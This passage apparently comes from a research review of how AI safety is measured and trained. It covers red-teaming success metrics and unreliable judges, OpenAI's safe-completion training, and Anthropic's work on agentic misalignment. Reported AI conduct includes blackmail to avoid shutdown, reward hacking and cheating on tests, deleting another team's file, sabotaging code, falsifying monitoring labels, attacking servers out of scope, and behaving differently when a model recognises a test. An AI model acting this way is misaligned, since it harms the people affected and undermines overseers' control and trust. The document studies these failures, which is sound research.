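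The test's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

These rates don't show which training targets produce more cheating, because the tracker doesn't identify the targets developers used. A low rate could come from better verifiers, safety training or other differences between the models. Rates also depend heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among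 agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

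## Red-teaming with a fixed target phrase or a judge of meaning

Developers and outside researchers use automated red-teaming to estimate how safe a model is. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model misbehave. This rate depends on the goal researchers set for the prompt search and on how they decide whether a response counts as misbehavior. Each choice can be based on exact wording or on meaning, and researchers can combine the two by searching for prompts that elicit a fixed phrase and then having a judge score the meaning of the final responses.

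### What each search looks for

A fixed-phrase search looks for a prompt that maximizes the probability that the model begins its reply with a specific compliant opening, chosen in advance. A judge-based search looks for a prompt that maximizes the average harmfulness score a judge gives to replies sampled from the model. If the judge is calibrated, meaning that its score for a reply equals the probability that the reply is harmful, this average is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply.

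Like training on an opening, a fixed-phrase search doesn't directly optimize what follows the phrase, so the model can produce it and then decline. The search also doesn't count harmful replies that begin differently. Suppose one prompt produces the phrase 60% of the time, 5% of those replies are harmful, and the model never gives a harmful reply without the phrase. The total probability of harm is 3%. Another prompt produces the phrase 1% of the time but produces harmful replies without it 40% of the time. A fixed-phrase search would rank the first prompt higher.

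How much this matters depends on the model. If its safety alignment is shallow, a compliant opening usually leads to a compliant answer, so the phrase is a fair indicator of harm. Training a model to recover from bad openings weakens that link, and the phrase becomes less informative as this defence improves. In the terms used earlier, the fixed-phrase objective is not consistent. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) kept the search method the same and changed only the objective. The judge-based version found far more failures, so tests based on a fixed phrase had overstated the models' robustness.

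### Investigator agents

Some researchers train a model to search for prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to read a description of a target behaviour and write a prompt x meant to produce it. The target can be an exact string y, with log p(y|x) as the reward, or a behaviour described in a rubric, with a judge model scoring the response.

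In the exact-string version, some investigators learned mostly to have the model repeat text from the prompt, which matches the string but gives little evidence of what the model tends to say. The researchers added rewards for variety, which led to other strategies. For harmful requests, they used a compliant opening as the target string and added a judge to the reward to check that the responses were actually harmful.

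The results don't all favour judges, however. For rubrics, Li and colleagues first tried optimizing prompts directly for the judge's score. They got much better results by training one model to write a response that would satisfy the rubric and another to find a prompt that produces that response. A complete response carries far more information about the goal than a stock opening does, and its probability gives the search a more detailed signal than the judge's score of the finished output.

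With 25 attempts at each, the investigators elicited 85% of the false beliefs the researchers had listed and 81% of a set of disordered behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model was both the model under test and the judge, and the investigators had been trained to raise that judge's scores, so some of the reported successes may be the judge's mistakes. Li and colleagues also report 100% success on 50 harmful requests, but they acknowledge that the separate grader they used for these sometimes counts harmless responses as harmful.

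### Refusal keywords and useful content

The cheapest way to score a response is to search it for phrases such as "I cannot" and count it as a failure of the model if none appears. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that this greatly exaggerates how well jailbreaks work. Their alternative has a language model judge whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

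score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A rambling reply that never refuses but rates only 0.25 for both specificity and persuasiveness scores 0.25, while keyword matching gives it full marks.

They compared several scoring methods with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses. In the table, bias is the average amount by which a method overrates harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

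| Scoring method | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Keyword matching tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order because, Souly and colleagues found, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals also tended to make models less capable. When they used the same jailbreaks on a model with no safety training, its answers got worse. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions rewritten in the same ways. In many apparent successes, therefore, the model didn't refuse but was unable to help.

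Keyword scoring can also make a model look safer than it is. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, audited their own earlier tests of models that read both images and text. Some defences had the model consider whether a request was harmful before answering. The model then used words like "harmful" in its answers, and the keyword list counted those words as signs of refusal. Among 28,000 responses to harmless questions, the list flagged 7,532 as refusals, whereas a language-model judge put the number at about 138. The judge was unreliable on rare refusals, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but its errors can't explain such a large gap. On harmful requests, adding two such defences raised the keyword safety score in 27 of 32 comparisons, but the surviving records are not enough to determine how much of the increase was real.

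Researchers still score responses by matching phrases because it takes almost no compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) relied mainly on a list of 30 phrases to score about 215,000 responses, though it also reported results from a language-model judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). Of these, 14 used refusal keywords, 39 used trained classifiers and 35 used prompted language models, and many combined methods.

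### Judges that disagree about the same responses

Wan and colleagues then applied eight scoring methods to the same outputs from two older Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and judged 48 harmful. The table shows how four of the methods did on the labelled responses.

| Scoring method | Harmful responses found (of 48) | Other responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
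| Refusal keywords | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 45 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 | 45 |

The keyword method did much better here than in the StrongREJECT comparison, probably because most responses were plain refusals. All eight methods agreed that 918 of the responses were harmless. But about 40% of the responses that the keyword method counted as failures were harmless according to the human label.

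The choice of judge could reverse a comparison between models. The attack succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%) according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and the moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's responses to requests for misinformation, while the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

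Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly mislead someone. StrongREJECT instead measures how useful a response would be to the person asking. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge's ratings from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when responses rated 3 or higher counted as successes, and 1.3% when only those rated 5 did.

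Prompted judges can also miss most harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with majority human labels on 596 responses. Precision and recall are for the "harmful" label. The last column follows from the paper's other figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53 |
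| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3 |

The same responses could thus yield a success rate of 53% or 3%. The three prompted judges were small models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so stronger judges would probably do better. The 596 responses also came from a set built to validate the HarmBench classifier.

Other evidence suggests no judge is reliable in every setting. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tested judges with small changes in formatting and wording, and found no configuration that was reliable throughout. Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) pointed out that StrongREJECT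 can give different scores to the same prompt.

### How a judge-based search reports false failures

A judge's mistakes matter more in a search than in a single test, because researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many sampled responses. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 63% after 1,000 samples and above 99.9% after 10,000, even if the model never misbehaves.

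A search guided by the judge's score keeps the prompts whose responses score highest, including those whose responses the judge overrates. This is the same process as reward hacking in training, except that the search changes the prompt instead of the weights. A judge-based search can therefore report failures that never happened, though it can also find real failures that a fixed-phrase search would miss.

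*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models. The judges did only slightly better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals and made the judges' task harder. But flagged responses are the ones that determine a reported success rate. Human ratings also showed no clear increase in harmfulness as the searches went on.

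The researchers corrected for false reports by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. In one case, this moved a method that samples very large numbers of responses from the highest success rate to the lowest. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Having judges vote helps less, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

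Gao recommends the same correction, but precision measured on one set of responses may not apply to another. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If only 5% of a safer model's responses were harmful, the classifier would flag about 20% of them, and only a quarter of those flagged would be harmful. Multiplying 20% by the published precision of 0.835 gives 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Researchers therefore need to label a sample from the test they want to correct.

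### Scoring refusal, help and results separately

Newer tests are designed to measure more than whether a response refused. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal. Its judges give each response that isn't a clear refusal two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it presents the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale is a violation, so a response that condemns an act and then explains how to do it still counts as harmful.

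Nine people who reviewed 40 responses agreed more on the final verdict than on the two ratings. Their reliability score was 0.88 for whether a response was unsafe, 0.54 for acceptance and 0.63 for practical help. The automated judges were too strict. On human-labelled responses, they flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the hazardous ones. In the benchmark itself, they flagged only 11.1% of responses to plain requests and 18.7% of responses to jailbreaks, so they must have flagged a much smaller share of the safe responses there. This is another sign that a judge's error rate depends on the responses it rates.

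When an AI agent takes actions, researchers can check what happened. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) compared its judges' verdicts with records of what agents had done, and one judge agreed with the records 94% of the time and another 98%. In every disagreement, the judge had reported a successful attack when the required effect hadn't occurred. *Fig* (2026), a later system for eliciting behaviours from AI models in games, fixes its rubrics in advance and distinguishes between attempting an action, carrying it out and achieving its result. A model's own report isn't enough to establish any of the three.

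Strict judges can also miss harmful responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, based its labels on the content of responses, not on compliant-sounding openings. On 600 examples, its judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of harmful ones. On the leaderboard, a jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of risk. If the judge's misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, and one that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and not count as universal. In July 2026 the researchers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but a judge with this error rate could have overlooked some that worked on most requests.

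## What AI developers report from training deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used fairly small models that researchers trained for the purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have also described changes to how they trained models they later released. Their reports cover stronger models and more realistic data, but outsiders can't repeat most of the work.

### From refusals to safe-completions

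*Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a method OpenAI used to train its reasoning models o1 and o3. The developers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, had a model write out its reasoning and an answer, and then removed the policy from the prompt before supervised fine-tuning. The model being trained therefore learned to reproduce reasoning about a policy that was not in its prompt. The developers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that had access to the policy.

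This training still treated most requests as a choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this can work badly. o3 gave full electrical details for igniting a firework composition when the request was phrased in neutral technical terms, but refused in one sentence when the same details were requested more bluntly.

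Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, bases the reward on the content of the reply instead of the apparent intent of the request. In the SFT stage, the model learns three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the RL stage, reward models score the reply's safety s and its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

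r = h × s

A reply can be helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. If a request is dangerous, full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and so receive a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness receives 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives might receive 0.5. A reward for refusing correctly would give both refusals the same score.

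The formula doesn't make safety a strict limit, though. Only severe or definite violations score 0, and borderline ones get an intermediate score. A reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 earns 0.54, more than the fully safe reply in the example. A model could therefore gain from violating the policy slightly, and how often it does so depends on how strictly the judge scores borderline cases.

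### Safe-completions in a controlled test and in GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and used a reasoning model to grade the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, where the user's intent is unclear and the information could be used for good or harm. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests.

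On malicious requests, the new version's safe replies also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of the gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. Replies therefore score higher for much the same things that the training reward favored.

The released models differed more. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. To check the automated grading, OpenAI had outside reviewers who didn't see its safety policy compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

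| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe or borderline safe (%) | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Average safety (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair (%) | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

The first two columns of figures are for the controlled pair. Average safety rose by 0.06 in that pair and by 0.13 from o3 to GPT-5. Other differences between the released models may explain their larger gain, or the method may work better in a stronger model, as the researchers believe. Helpfulness rose by nearly the same amount in both pairs, which makes it more likely that the new safety training caused that increase.

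OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy prohibited nearly anything resembling instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one prohibits replies that would materially help someone cause harm and allows general overviews. Part of the gain in helpfulness could come from the looser policy, at least in the comparison of released models.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These percentages leave out safe replies, so a model could lower its percentage by producing more mild failures. On the larger set of prompts, however, severe failures also fell as a share of all replies, so this probably isn't the main explanation. In the human ratings, clearly unsafe replies fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half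 between o3 and GPT-5.

### Both methods rewarded meaning

These comparisons provide little evidence about exact-token targets, because both the older and the newer method start with SFT on written responses and continue with RL in which a judge scores the model's own reply. The difference is that the older method rewards a correct decision to comply or refuse, while the newer one rewards a safe and useful reply.

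A stock refusal doesn't have to come from a token-level loss. In an example OpenAI published, o1 reasons through the policy and then gives a one-sentence refusal that follows the company's style guidelines for refusals. The controlled comparison is decent evidence that having a judge score the whole reply works better than having it score a yes-or-no decision, at least for ambiguous requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in the field towards training models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives.

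### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of a staged scenario in which it faced shutdown. Models from four other developers did so in 79% to 95% of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all the alignment data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

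The table compares their two main remedies, SFT on look-alike scenarios and SFT on advice conversations, by Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

| Training data | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None added | 22 |
| Look-alike scenarios, ordinary good responses (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Look-alike scenarios, responses that discuss ethics (about 30 million tokens) | 3 |
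| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | 1 |
| Advice conversations (3 million tokens) | about 1 |
| Advice conversations, without the step that revises the prompts | 2 |
| Advice conversations, without the step that rewrites the responses | 19 |

As described earlier, the look-alike training didn't improve results on the separate automated audits. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same problem. Anthropic trained it on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

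The last row of the table concerns the advice data. To produce this data, Claude wrote a scenario, revised it, answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's principles, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant principles in view. Without the final rewrite, the training barely helped, so the choice of advice as a topic can't explain the result by itself. Nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

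It is less certain that ethical reasoning caused the improvement from 15% to 3%. The extra instructions behind that improvement also included being transparent, respecting rules and leaving final decisions to people. The experiment didn't compare the same responses with and without the reasoning, so the two sets may differ in other ways that matter. The "reasoning" was also part of the visible reply, because the model's separate thinking before answering was turned off.

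All of these runs used the same exact-token loss, so the results support using richer training text, not changing the loss. Kutasov and colleagues mention that the same prompts had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards but give no figures, so readers can't compare the two kinds of target.

The appendix describes a variant that reverses inoculation prompting. The researchers trained the model on well-behaved responses to prompts that included an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, which lowered misbehaviour further. This result fits the gradient explanation for inoculation, since a good response is less probable after a ruthless instruction.

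### Documents, stories and what survives RL

Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. This method is close to model spec midtraining. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the current version crucial to training and emphasizes that it explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail.

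The format of the text also mattered. When the researchers turned the documents into question-and-answer chats, keeping the information and the loss function the same, the model learned the constitution less well. They suspect that a model which learns new facts about itself from chats may instead learn that the assistant makes things up.

It isn't clear why the stories helped. Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of them to show healthy ways of handling stress and criticism, but they say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. OpenAI's negative result on midtraining gives some reason to doubt that the details matter. In OpenAI's chat tests, models trained on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI did at least as well as a model trained on neither. Perhaps the documents mainly made alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

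The two companies also report different results on whether the effect survives RL, but these don't conflict, because the companies trained for different things. Anthropic gave four versions of a small model the same RL on harmlessness, and the versions that began better aligned stayed better aligned. At OpenAI, the differences on questions close to the documents shrank during training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. That training included no safety data, whereas Anthropic's RL rewarded the behaviour the documents described.

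Anthropic found an easy way to improve RL itself. Its older training conversations had simple system prompts and no tools. Anthropic added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and left the users' requests unchanged. Behaviour on the three tests then improved somewhat faster.

### Later work on traits and principles

OpenAI has since reported broad generalization from RL alone in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations, which made up a small part of an otherwise ordinary RL run. The resulting model did better than a model with the same starting point and the same amount of RL on 44 of 53 tests of deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other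 problems.

Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour on tests unrelated to health, and training without health or science conversations still improved the health results. This resembles Claude's transfer from advice to action, except that this training used a meaning-level reward and no special documents beforehand. Broad generalization seems possible with either kind of target when the training data cover general traits or principles. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not run SFT on the same conversations, so their results don't show that RL was the better choice.

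They also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Outside health, the model trained on beneficial traits resisted this much better than the comparison model. But the comparison model in that test had received no RL, so some of the resistance may come from RL in general.

A less encouraging study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026), trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons for the rules, another said that they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third based the other rules on the value of serving American interests. Each model was trained on documents, with SFT, and with RL using a judge.

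The reasons made little difference on any of the tests. The training also didn't reduce harmful actions in scenarios like Anthropic's, and two of the three trained models took such actions somewhat more often than before. These results count against a simple claim that explaining rules makes alignment generalize. But the study used one small model, trained once on each constitution. Explanations like Anthropic's might also work better than appeals to American interests, which are a strange reason to avoid harming people.

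Khursheed and colleagues then applied RL that rewarded breaking the rules. One version rewarded answers to harmful requests in a particular format, and the constitution training slowed the shift toward answering but didn't prevent it. When these models did answer, they usually argued in their reasoning that the rule didn't apply, while the original model often gave no justification. In the other version, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks. Mixing in a reward for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating, though the models still cheated about half as often as the original on simple text tasks that were unlike the training tasks. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training environments encourage it.

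### How much weight the companies' reports can bear

The controlled experiments are the most informative part of these reports because the researchers changed one stage and compared the results. Differences between released models are harder to interpret. OpenAI says that o3 and GPT-5 differ in architecture, data and general ability. Anthropic changed other training data, RL environments and rewards between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, along with the methods it describes. Neither company has published the full training data, so outsiders can't rerun the training with one change removed.

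Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios similar to those in the test, so their scores are weak evidence of generalization. Later models' scores are better evidence, but their pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test. In the experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

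A score of zero on a misbehaviour test may no longer distinguish one company's methods from another's. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) recreated a blackmail and a corporate espionage scenario, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI avoided the harmful action in every run, though there were few runs. The paper calls for harder and less public tests. *AM-Bench* (2026), a newer outside test, still elicits misbehaviour from several developers' models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and reasoned fully about the situation in 99.5% of the test's scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. This fits Anthropic's account of its newer training, although Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well in some of the remaining scenarios but reasoned incompletely.

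Models may also behave well because they recognize a test. According to Anthropic's model card, quoted in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, even though only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that in a joint study with OpenAI, alignment training at least doubled how often the model showed awareness of being tested. If the training methods in these reports have a similar effect, part of the measured improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

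Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from showing that their models are safe, and they choose which experiments to publish. They have also published unflattering results, which are easier to trust, including the failure of look-alike training at Anthropic and of alignment midtraining at OpenAI. OpenAI's use of reviewers who hadn't seen its policy also makes its results more credible, because otherwise its own models would have graded replies by its own rules.

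Serious failures have continued since these methods came into use. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of tests in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. Khursheed and colleagues cite two incidents outside such tests. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, despite noting in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.
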